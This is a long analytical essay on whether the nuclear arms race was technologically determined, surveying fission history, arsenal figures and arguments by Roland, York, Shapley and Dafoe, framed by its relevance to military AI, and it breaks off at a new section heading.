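# Was the Nuclear Arms Race Technologically Determined, and What Does the Answer Say about Military AI?

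## What happened in the nuclear arms race, and what would it mean for technology to have determined it?

The nuclear arms race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more and better nuclear weapons, along with the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them. It began after 1945 and slowed when the Cold War ended around 1990. Seven other states have nuclear weapons today. Historians, sociologists and strategists still disagree about what drove the race. Some attribute it mostly to the technology, arguing that once physicists knew how to split the atom, the rest followed more or less by itself. Others point to fear of the rival, the interests of laboratories and armed services, or decisions by particular leaders that could have gone differently.

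The argument has attracted new interest now that governments are arming themselves with AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarize nuclear history in a paragraph, then suggest that a reader could substitute AI for nuclear weapons and see a similar history unfolding. Whether that substitution works depends on what happened in the nuclear arms race and why.

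### From fission to the end of New START

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei, so physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible.

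Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each decided during the Second World War to build an atomic bomb. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. Britain joined the American programme, the Manhattan Project, as a junior partner in 1943. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Two weeks after the first was dropped, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet effort into a crash programme. Negotiations at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control began in 1946 and failed. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than Moscow had planned and several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

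The hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion fuel, came next. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop it. A device the United States tested in November 1952 yielded 10 megatons, equal to ten million tons of TNT, and one it tested in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

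In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket that can reach another continent, and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. Many people in Washington concluded that America was falling behind. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the "missile gap" was in America's favour, and by 1962, on Holloway's figures, the United States had 203 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 36. In 1960 the United States had also begun to send nuclear-powered submarines to sea with ballistic missiles aboard. From 1950 to 1962 the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons to more than 27,000, and the Soviet one from a handful to about 3,300. In 1970 the United States deployed the first MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target), and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

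Governments began signing treaties to limit nuclear weapons during this build-up. A 1963 agreement banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most other states have promised never to acquire the weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, in a separate interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers. They did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both countries kept adding warheads. The first treaties to bring large cuts were the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991.

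World stockpiles peaked in 1986 at an estimated 70,300 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The American stockpile had already peaked in 1967, at a little over 31,000, so the later growth was mostly Soviet. Most of the decline came in the 1990s, and Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit it to more recent agreements.

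At the start of 2026 nine states held about 12,187 warheads, roughly a sixth of the peak.

| State | First nuclear test | Warheads in military stockpile, 2026 | Total including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
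| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same total, but it is not an independent check because the same analysts lead both counts. The figures are uncertain because governments disclose little. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads, some 200 more than the table shows.

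The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number that armed forces could use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Part of that rise comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces, so it overstates how many warheads were added that year. The growth is clearer in China, whose arsenal Kristensen and Korda put at about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. They also estimate that China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States.

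New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits informally for a year, but Washington never formally answered, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

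The United States and Russia now have no legally binding limits on their strategic forces. *After New START* (2026) calls this the first time since the early 1970s, but the 1972 launcher freeze lapsed in 1977 and the United States never ratified its successor, so for some years the two governments kept to ceilings that did not legally bind them, much as Russia now says it is doing. In 2026, however, no arms control talks are under way in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), although Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

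### Some terms from strategy

In an arms race, rivals arm unusually fast and in competition with each other. A state that replaces old missiles on a routine schedule is arming but not racing. The 1950s clearly fit this definition. The situation in 2026 is harder to classify because the American stockpile is roughly stable, and the new American ICBM is at least four years late and the new Russian one more than eight, but China is building launchers quickly.

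States can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too. Nuclear weapons make this problem worse because they can be aimed at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities, a strategy called counterforce. A government may want counterforce weapons only to limit the damage if war comes, but its rival sees a force that could disarm it in a surprise attack.

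The usual remedy is a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to allow a devastating retaliation. Missile submarines provide one because they are hard to find. In the 1950s neither side could be sure it had this capability. Holloway writes that both sides planned to make the other's nuclear forces their first target, and that both had an incentive to strike first if war seemed imminent. Neither did. Each expected some retaliation whatever it did, and each side's leaders knew that the other's also regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe.

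### Two claims inside one word

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society, leaving little to human choice. A person can accept the claim about how technology develops without accepting the claim about its effects on society, and vice versa.

The historian of technology Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, illustrates the idea that technology follows its own path with a multi-volume Oxford history from the 1950s. In that history, one kind of electrical generator gives way to a better kind, and society appears only afterwards, as the thing affected. His main example of the idea that technology shapes society is Lynn White's account of medieval farming. In White's account, the heavy soils of northern Europe needed a heavy plough, which needed eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so villagers pooled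 their animals and land, and a new kind of community grew up around the plough. Hughes also describes work that contradicts the idea of a single path. Louis Hunter showed in 1949 that engineers used the same basic invention to build steamboats for the Mississippi and its tributaries that differed in technical detail from those on eastern rivers and coasts, because the waters differed.

The claim about the path, applied to nuclear weapons, is that fission led to the bomb, the bomb to the hydrogen bomb, and so on through missiles to MIRVs, and that politicians could delay this sequence but hardly divert it. An example of the claim about effects is the common belief that nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers, which Hughes lists among the determinist assumptions of the news media. There is some evidence for a milder version. Holloway shows that the hydrogen bomb tests shook Eisenhower,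 Churchill and the Soviet premier Malenkov, and argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear states each understood nuclear war to be unacceptable and knew that the others understood it. The hydrogen bomb would have changed politics in this way even if building it had been entirely optional, so whether technology determined the arms race is mainly a question about the path.

Historians who study where technologies come from mostly reject the idea that technology develops along a path of its own. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that they generally see technologies as social products, open to democratic control. Military history has had less of this scrutiny. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, finds that military historians have generally sidestepped the concept of technological determinism and can slip into determinist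 explanations without noticing. Weapons might also be a special case, because a state that refuses a decisive weapon may lose a war, whereas a village that kept its old plough could go on farming. This resembles Allan Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism, the view that military and economic competition weeds out societies that refuse useful technologies.

### Weaker versions: imperative and momentum

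Strict determinism is the view that no plausible decision would have changed the path of the arms race. Few people defend this kind of claim about anything. A more common view is the technological imperative, which holds that when something can be built, there is strong pressure to build it, though people can refuse. If a government abandoned even one attainable and useful weapon, and nobody later built it, that would refute strict determinism as a general rule. It would be weak evidence against the technological imperative, which implies only that such refusals will be uncommon and hard to sustain.

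Thomas Hughes proposed a position between determinism and free choice in an essay for Smith's collection, Hughes (1994), *Technological momentum*. It concerns large technical systems such as electricity supply, which the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Momentum*, describes as complex networks of people and devices. While such a system is young, the people around it can shape it fairly freely. As it grows, it acquires specialised factories, trained staff, careers and sunk investment. Changing its direction then becomes expensive, and society increasingly adapts to the system. Whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology therefore depends partly on the system's age.

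The Manhattan Project looks like a case of technological momentum. Its purpose was to build the bomb before Germany did, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the project had factories in several states and more than 100,000 workers. The continuing war with Japan is another possible explanation, because it gave the United States a new reason to finish the bomb.

The Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's Minuteman III ICBMs, may be a present-day example of technological momentum. Kristensen and Korda report that its cost has risen about 81 per cent above the original projections, and that apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives were available before it was approved. The programme continues, much as an electricity company might keep building a half-finished power station because of what it has already invested. A determinist reading fits less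 well, because nothing about rockets or warheads required this missile over the cheaper options. Momentum can also run out, as it did when the United States and Russia dismantled most of the nuclear arsenals they had built.

### Three models of why states arm

Technology is only one possible cause of the arms race. In *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), the international relations scholar Barry Buzan set out three models that cover much of the later debate. In the action-reaction model, each side arms because the other does. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from armed services, laboratories, manufacturers and politicians within the state, who gain from new weapons whatever the rival does. In the technological imperative model, general technical progress keeps making existing weapons obsolete and new ones possible, and states have to keep up to stay secure.

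More than one model can apply to the same decision. American scientists had worked on a hydrogen bomb since the war without finding a workable design, and the Soviet test of 1949 gave the effort a new push, so at least two of the models can each explain part of the decision of 1950. The technological model is the one most likely to turn into a stronger claim than its author intended. Buzan and Herring (1998), *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, is a reworking of Buzan's earlier book, and a reviewer noted that it tried to avoid the technological determinism evident in the original.

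### How to test the claim, and on what

An outcome is contingent if a plausible difference in earlier choices or events would have changed it. In a counterfactual test, a historian supposes that an earlier decision went differently, keeps everything else the same, and works out whether the outcome would still have happened. The different decision has to be one that people at the time could really have made. The historian also has to consider who else might have done the same thing later. If one government refuses to develop an invention and another develops it instead, the refusal changes only who invents it and when.

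If the United States had not used its bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union might well have tested its first bomb later than 1949. Stalin regarded Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, and he decreed a crash programme within two weeks. But a Soviet project already existed, and it is hard to imagine Stalin doing without the weapon for good once he knew the Americans had it. Without the bombing of Japan, the Soviet bomb would plausibly have been delayed but not prevented.

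Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, similarly concludes that for technology in general, policy can do a lot to alter timing, sequence and details, but the major technologies probably arrive eventually. This is a judgement, since nobody can rerun history to check it. Researchers can instead compare states that faced similar choices, and study decisions so close that a small change might have reversed them.

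"Was the arms race determined?" therefore needs splitting up. There are at least six outcomes to explain, and they may have different explanations.

**Whether anyone would build the bomb.** Three governments set out to build a bomb within a few years of the discovery of fission, and France decided to in stages during the 1950s. With that many separate decisions, it is hard to imagine a world in which people knew about fission but never built a bomb. Still, Germany's 1942 decision shows that a capable state at war could judge the bomb not worth the effort.

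The case for contingency is much stronger for the timing of the bomb. The first bomb was ready in 1945 because a rich country at war spent enormous sums on it, out of fear of a German project that barely existed. In peacetime, a bomb based on the same physics might have gone years without funding.

**In what form.** Nuclear explosives can go into bombs, shells, and missiles of any range. The two superpowers made different choices, partly because of geography, as with Hunter's steamboats. The United States had bases close to the Soviet Union, which had none near America. Soviet planners therefore concentrated at first on medium-range bombers and missiles that could hit those bases. Holloway gives technical reasons for this as well as strategic ones.

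Technology seems to explain the number of warheads least. Britain and France also mastered the hydrogen bomb and the submarine-launched missile, but each settled for a few hundred warheads while the superpowers built tens of thousands. Technology limited how many warheads a country could build, but something else must explain the gap between 290 and 70,300.

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine, although the basic science is old and many other countries have nuclear industries. Any explanation based on technical feasibility alone would predict more nuclear powers than actually exist.

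The arsenals clearly affected war plans. In 1950 planners on both sides expected American atomic bombing to be followed by long land campaigns, and by 1960 both expected a war to open with a full-scale nuclear strike. Yet no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In 1953 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and his administration's policy that year was to treat them as available for use like other munitions. His officials studied using them in Korea but found few good targets and strong opposition among America's allies. He threatened China with them in 1955 and 1958 over small islands held by Taiwan, and according to Holloway he was not bluffing.

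## Why do some historians say the weapons chose themselves?

In 2010 Alex Roland, a military historian at Duke University, published "Was the Nuclear Arms Race Deterministic?" in the journal *Technology and Culture*. Reading notes of the same title by blu3mo quote the article's claim that the superpowers did not choose their weapons and instead "the weapons chose themselves". The phrase is a figure of speech, since officials in Washington and Moscow did order the weapons, but they kept ordering the same kinds.

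Roland argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were very different societies and could have competed with quite different weapons, yet they built arsenals that matched in kind and stayed in proportion to each other. If each society had shaped its weapons to suit itself, the weapons should have differed too. Roland infers from their similarity that the technology offered only one way forward and both countries took it. He adds that strategists fitted their strategies to the weapons, though one would expect the reverse, and that the two societies grew more alike as they built the same things.

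Good evidence supports the premise that the two countries developed weapons differently. According to *How technology fuels the arms race*, scientists in government and private companies led the development of new American weapons from the bottom up. Soviet military research was centralised, hierarchical and so secretive that it held back innovation. Yet these different systems both produced hydrogen bombs on intercontinental missiles.

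The argument that the arsenals matched because technology allowed only one path is weaker. It relies on what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, which compares cases that share an outcome but differ in nearly everything else, and treats whatever else they have in common as the probable cause. But the two superpowers shared more than the laws of physics. Each was the other's main enemy, and each could watch and copy what the other built. Either fact could also explain why their arsenals matched.

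### Social force and directional force

Roland does not conclude that the arms race was determined. According to blu3mo, he thinks historians are right to reject every kind of determinism, and finds that historians of technology mostly bring up the doctrine to attack it. But he also thinks the discussion shouldn't stop there, because technology often greatly influences the direction of history.

Roland had met the same difficulty earlier, in *Technology and War* (1997), when he examined Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*, a huge interdisciplinary project of the interwar years. Wright divided the history of war into four stages and made technology the driving cause of the modern one, but he also listed political, economic, cultural and religious drives behind modern wars. Roland concluded that Wright's model suggested a technological determinism that Wright's own analysis could not support.

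Yet Roland argues in the same paper that nuclear weapons explain why war killed fewer people in the second half of the twentieth century. He puts the fall between 1950 and 1995 at 82 per cent, though the Korean War began in 1950, so starting from that year makes the fall look larger. Someone who makes such a strong claim about the effects of a technology needs a way to say that technology matters enormously without saying that it determines everything.

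His 2010 article uses "social force" for a technology's impact on society and "directional force" for its tendency to keep progressing along one trajectory. These are milder versions of technological determinism's two claims, about a technology's effects and its path, because people can resist a force and other forces can outweigh it. The fall in war deaths would be an example of social force, and the steady improvement of missile accuracy would be an example of directional force.

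The new terms improve on the old one because they allow for degrees. A historian can ask whether directional force was stronger for the first atomic bomb than for MIRVs, or how it compared with fear of the rival. But the explanation is circular if the only sign of a strong directional force is that somebody built the weapon. Historians would need a separate measure of the force, such as how many teams reached the same design without contact, or how much political effort it took to stop a project.

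The political theorist Langdon Winner described the opposite mistake thirty years earlier. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) accepted that social and economic forces shape technologies, but warned that this point, taken literally, implies that technical things do not matter at all, so that one could explain a weapon exactly as one explains a welfare policy. Roland's terms are meant to avoid both mistakes.

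Roland returned to the question ten years later, in a comment on papers by two other military historians, Kelly DeVries and David Zimmerman. In *Is military technology deterministic?*, Roland (2020) concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic, and recommends language that would let historians leave what he calls a rhetorical battleground. His conclusion implies that the arms race wasn't deterministic either, but human behaviour can be fairly predictable without being deterministic, as rush-hour traffic is. This leaves open how strong the pressure behind the arms race was and where it came from.

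### Insiders who blamed the technologists

Roland also proposed that historians ask why people in the past believed or argued that technology drives history, instead of asking whether it does. Some of the people who made nuclear weapons, or advised the governments that bought them, argued that it did.

The most famous remark comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. At his security hearing in 1954 he explained that his opposition had faded because the 1949 design was poor, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue with it. He said more generally that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Oppenheimer was describing a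 temptation, and his own advice in 1949 shows that a scientist could recommend against a weapon. But his objections weakened as soon as the engineering improved, which does not help the case for free choice.

The physicist Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, Los Alamos's rival, and later held senior posts at the Pentagon. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he wrote that weapons technology had "a life of its own" and that policy and politics hardly affected it.

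*Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (York, 1970) gives MIRV as an example. In York's account, the US Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1955 whether a missile could shoot down another missile. Bell's engineers thought so, and the Nike Zeus programme began late the next year. In early 1958 a Pentagon committee pointed out that an attacker could defeat such a defence, for example with decoys or several warheads on one missile. By about 1960 the designers of America's own offensive missiles were working on these ideas. At first they meant to scatter the warheads around a single target, like a shotgun. Soon they found ways to aim each warhead at a separate target, which is how MIRV works.

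York gave three reasons for the last step, separate aiming. It gave the attacker more flexibility, it made the defender's problem harder, and, because it was more complicated and expensive, it offered engineers "a still better means of displaying their technological virtuosity". He told the senators that American defence designers had set a problem for American offence designers, who solved it and set one in return, and that Soviet provocation was not the main cause of these early developments. But he allowed that evidence of a Soviet missile defence had added to the pressure by 1960, and he treated the later decision to deploy MIRVs as a reaction to the defences around Moscow. So his evidence for a race among engineers applies more to the invention of MIRV than to its deployment.

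York also wrote in *Race to Oblivion* that "our unilateral decisions" had set the rate and scale of most steps in the race, which sounds like the opposite of determinism. The two passages are compatible if technology set the direction and American governments set the pace and scale. York saw how much choice there was over scale. After Sputnik, the armed services were building six kinds of missile when he thought three would have been enough, and nothing in rocketry required the other three.

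Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence and later to the whole government, blamed his own profession more directly. In an interview summarised by GBH (*Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987*), he argued that weapons scientists drive the arms race because military and political leaders would have nothing to act on without their work. His example was Livermore's research on nuclear-powered lasers. He understood that this work had prompted the physicist Edward Teller to approach President Reagan, and that their contact led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

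This shows that scientists' work was necessary, not that it was the cause. Reagan could have listened to Teller and done nothing. Zuckerman seems to have thought so too, since he wrote in *Britain and the bomb* (1981) that "the politicians will have to take charge of the technical men". He thought a British prime minister with a parliamentary majority had the authority to overrule the experts, and recalled that Harold Macmillan had publicly committed himself in 1960 to a complete ban on nuclear tests without needing the agreement of his military chiefs or weapons laboratories. An American president needed the support of the Senate, which was under pressure from the services and from industry. On this view, the technologists' power depended on their country's constitution.

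The Norway-based peace researcher Marek Thee looked at research budgets more than individual scientists. In *Military Technology, Military Strategy and the Arms Race*, Thee (1986) argued that military research and development had acquired a self-sustaining momentum, backed by a complex of military, industrial and bureaucratic interests. He later called technology the "push power" behind armaments, which then set off the "pull power" of the political economy. He proposed spending less on military research and having national and international bodies assess new technologies early, which only makes sense if governments can reduce the push.

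### Technology creep

These accounts all give a large part to enthusiasts who promote exciting new weapons. The journalist Deborah Shapley (1980), in the journal *Daedalus*, instead described "technology creep", the gradual accumulation of small improvements that nobody at the top of government decides on. Scientists advertise what their work could do, programme managers want to test improvements, and the armed services want the latest version of what they already have.

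Her main example was missile accuracy. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. By Shapley's figures, the early American Titan missiles had a CEP of 3,000 feet. Minuteman II reduced it to 2,000 feet in the 1960s, and Minuteman III to 1,020 feet in the 1970s. A programming change then reduced it to 600 feet, at a cost of only $4 million for all 550 Minuteman IIIs.

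Improvements of this size matter because accuracy counts for far more than explosive power against a hardened target such as a missile silo. York told the senators that a threefold gain in accuracy makes up for a warhead 25 times weaker, and a 4.6-fold gain for one 100 times weaker. The yield needed falls roughly with the cube of the gain in accuracy, so improving accuracy from 3,000 feet to 600 is worth about as much as multiplying the warhead's yield by 125.

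The American government consistently said that it did not want to be able to destroy the Soviet missile force in a first strike. It limited Minuteman III to 550 missiles partly for this reason, and Congress cut work on more precise guidance for submarine missiles in 1974 and 1975. American ICBMs still became accurate enough to look like a first-strike force, and Shapley wrote that the country was acquiring a capability it did not seek.

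Shapley also offers some evidence for Roland's point that strategists fitted strategy to weapons. In the early 1970s the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the United States would consider a limited nuclear war in which its most accurate missiles would strike selected military targets. Shapley thought this was partly a rationalisation of what the missiles could already do. In the Soviet Union, however, the doctrine came first. It already called for destroying American missiles in the early 1960s, when Soviet forces had no hope of doing so, and better accuracy later brought the forces into line with it. The two countries therefore followed a similar technical path under different strategies, which favours Roland's claim about the path, but strategy clearly followed the weapons only in the United States.

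Shapley distinguished technology creep from the technological imperative because leaders sometimes cancelled or changed a weapon. She also warned that technology was only one factor, alongside political, bureaucratic and cultural ones. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie went further in his later study of missile guidance, arguing that accuracy kept improving because particular organisations wanted it to and paid for it.

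Unlike insiders who blamed the technologists, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought the build-up continued because the superpowers used nuclear weapons mainly as political tools, without facing what the weapons could actually do (Panofsky, 1981, *Science, technology and the arms race*). He would presumably have expected political leaders to find reasons for more weapons even if the laboratories had been less inventive.

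York and Zuckerman deserve to be taken seriously because they blamed people like themselves, which someone looking for an excuse would be unlikely to do. But their experience was American and British, and Zuckerman admitted that he did not know how much influence the Soviet military had over the country's leaders. The argument from matching arsenals requires evidence about what was happening on both sides.

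### Why competition might produce a single path

Even if the insiders are right about the laboratories, they do not explain why a whole society could not refuse. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation in 2015. He thought scholars were wrong to use "technological determinism" mainly as an insult. He used the term for a family of claims that give technology a larger role than usual, either because it develops somewhat independently or because it shapes society, and he argued that such claims can be true under particular conditions.

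The most important condition is scale. A study of one laboratory over five years shows people arguing and budgets changing, and a different decision seems easy to imagine. Across many countries over two centuries, those differences largely stop mattering, and industrial societies with broadly similar armies replace the others. Dafoe argues that constructivists, who stress how social choices shape technology, may be right at the small scale and determinists at the large one.

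His military-economic adaptationism explains how the large pattern could arise without technology having any will of its own. Societies use different technologies, organise themselves around them in different ways, and compete in war and trade. A society that refuses a technology that makes its rivals much stronger risks conquest or poverty unless it starts to imitate them, so over time fewer societies do without the technology. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, it imitated its rivals and built a modern army and navy within a few decades. No law of engineering required this, but Japan would otherwise have remained vulnerable to countries that already had such forces.

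Dafoe treats this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which competition need not be military or economic. If what survives depends on prestige or political taste, the result can look like what constructivists describe.

Military-economic adaptationism therefore predicts convergence only on things that substantially affect survival. It could explain why great powers would not go without nuclear weapons for long while a hostile power had them, but it is much less useful for explaining whether a missile should carry one warhead or ten. The arms race also doesn't fit neatly into either of Dafoe's scales, because it lasted only about 45 years and had two main contestants, which left little time and few competitors for selection to act on.

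The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture looks similar, but it doesn't depend on war or the elimination of societies. As the Oxford researcher Sandberg quotes it in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Beyond continued effort, it requires only that somebody eventually wants each capability enough to develop it. Sandberg calls it in a sense a denial that technology is path-dependent, at least over the total span of history. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and others had built most of it by 1991.

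Even if the conjecture is true, it explains little about the arms race. It concerns capabilities, so it is satisfied once someone can build a hydrogen bomb, whether or not anyone then builds 30,000. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because any unbuilt weapon might still appear in a thousand years. Sandberg points out that the order in which technologies arrive can still be contingent and matter a great deal. He imagines a world that developed space rockets before it discovered radioactivity, where people might have settled beyond Earth before they could destroy themselves with nuclear weapons.

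### The arsenals were partly copies

The strongest objection to the argument from matching arsenals is that the Soviet Union copied some of its weapons. Spies including the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists used that design for their first test in 1949. They had their own, lighter design by then, which was considerably more powerful when they tested it in 1951, but the American one was known to work, and failure would have been dangerous for everyone involved. Soviet engineers had also copied the American B-29 bomber from aircraft that landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944.

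If two countries invent the same weapon independently, that is good evidence that the technology leads to it, but most of that evidence disappears if one country copied the other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to a study that compared customs across many societies, because some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source and so would not be separate cases.

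The more one country copied the other, the less the resemblance between their arsenals proves that only one path existed. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose two arsenals would be certain to match if only one path existed, and two isolated countries would match by luck one time in ten if many paths existed. A match then favours the single path by ten to one. Now suppose one country spies on the other and copies what looks useful, so that the arsenals would match eight times in ten even with many paths open. A match would then favour the single path by only 1.25 to one.

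The amount of copying varied a good deal from weapon to weapon.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | First test 1945 | First test 1949 | Soviet scientists copied an American design |
| Full hydrogen bomb | First test 1952 | First test 1955 | Soviet physicists knew that the American device had worked; historians dispute how much else they learned |
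| ICBM | Development from 1954, first full-range flight 1958 | First successful test 1957 | Separate programmes, but both drew on the German V-2 rocket |
| MIRV | Deployed 1970 | Deployed 1975 | York thought the American programme had probably stimulated the Soviet one |

The ICBM is the strongest evidence for Roland's argument. The Soviet Union tested one first, but the Americans had started theirs three years before that test, so neither simply copied the other's finished missile. York wrote that the two sides sometimes took the first steps at about the same time. But both had studied captured V-2s and employed German rocket engineers, so even these programmes had a common origin.

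Shapley cites the historian Annie Kriegel's view that Soviet leaders preferred to let others pay for expensive innovations and then copy whatever proved usable. But Shapley also describes Soviet design bureaus that kept modifying their own earlier models. The MiG-25 fighter, for example, was a cautious variant of aircraft the Soviets had already tested, though many Americans assumed it was a response to the American B-70 bomber.

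A defender of Dafoe could reply that the theory predicts copying, since imitation is one of the ways competition removes differences. That is fair, but if the Soviet Union built weapons because the United States had built them first, a different American choice might have led to a different Soviet one. In that case, the resemblance does not show that the United States could not have chosen differently.

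### Better evidence for a single path

Better evidence comes from people who could not copy each other, and it exists for the idea of an atomic bomb. In 1939, within months of the discovery of fission, physicists in Paris, New York, Berlin and Leningrad were all working on chain reactions in uranium. They read the same journals, but none of them had a bomb to copy. This strongly supports the view that any competent group could have discovered that a bomb was possible.

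Countries other than the two superpowers provide another test. The McMahon Act, a US law of 1946, cut Britain off from American bomb designs, but Britain still tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1957. China tested one in 1967, years after Soviet advisers had left, and France did in 1968. These cases are not fully independent, because each country already knew that such a bomb was possible, and that knowledge helps designers a lot. But they suggest that any country with a working fission bomb, good physicists and enough determination could build a hydrogen bomb.

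The sizes of the same countries' arsenals are evidence against a single path. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that China kept a small deterrent for decades although both superpowers had far larger forces. The essay attributes the size and make-up of the Soviet arsenal largely to the Military Industrial Commission, a powerful defence procurement body that weak political leaders barely controlled. If that is right, the superpowers' arsenals resembled each other partly by coincidence, because each country's domestic system tended to overproduce weapons.

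Even the superpowers' arsenals were much more alike in their general types of weapon than in which missiles they included and how many. Both sides had bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, but York noted that the Soviet Union kept a far larger share of its deterrent in fixed land-based missiles. It also built much heavier missiles, which was a disadvantage until MIRV made it possible to use the extra room for more warheads.

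Another risk is choosing cases to fit the argument. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, makes this point about the broader claim that all civilisations converged on the same technologies, which is circular if a society only counts as a civilisation once it has those technologies. Similarly, anyone who picks out the two countries with enormous nuclear arsenals and then compares their arsenals is bound to find them alike. A comparison that includes Britain, France and China is fairer and shows less similarity.

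### Selection without a war

Dafoe's mechanism is also hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Defeat in war is the most obvious way for competition to eliminate a society that refuses a useful technology. The superpowers never fought each other directly, so no one learned whether 10,000 warheads would have served a country better than 300.

Without that test, the theory should predict strong convergence on weapons that governments could try out and weaker convergence on those they could not. Regional wars tested fighter aircraft and tanks to some extent. No war tested the details of a nuclear arsenal, so wasteful designs and odd proportions could survive for decades. The history fits this prediction. The nuclear states kept arsenals of very different sizes, and all of them survived the Cold War except the Soviet Union, which had the most warheads. American protection may explain how Britain and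 France managed with few warheads, but it is harder to explain China's small arsenal that way, because China was on bad terms with both superpowers in the late 1960s.

Economic competition continued throughout, and it could select against weapons as well as for them. A state that spends heavily on warheads it cannot use has less to spend on everything else. Historians disagree about how far military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse, but anyone whose theory includes economic competition cannot assume that more weapons always improved a state's chance of survival.

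Many strategists expected competition to stop for a different reason. If both sides have enough weapons to destroy each other after any attack, building more looks pointless. In a book discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green asks why the superpowers, especially the United States, still kept competing between 1969 and 1979. Selection through defeat cannot explain it, because neither side had been defeated.

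Leaders who fear losing a future war can copy a rival's weapon long before anyone uses it, and this may be the most plausible form of Dafoe's mechanism in the nuclear case. But then the pressure to copy comes from what leaders believe about the rival, and those beliefs can be as wrong as the American belief in a missile gap.

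## Did each side simply react to the other?

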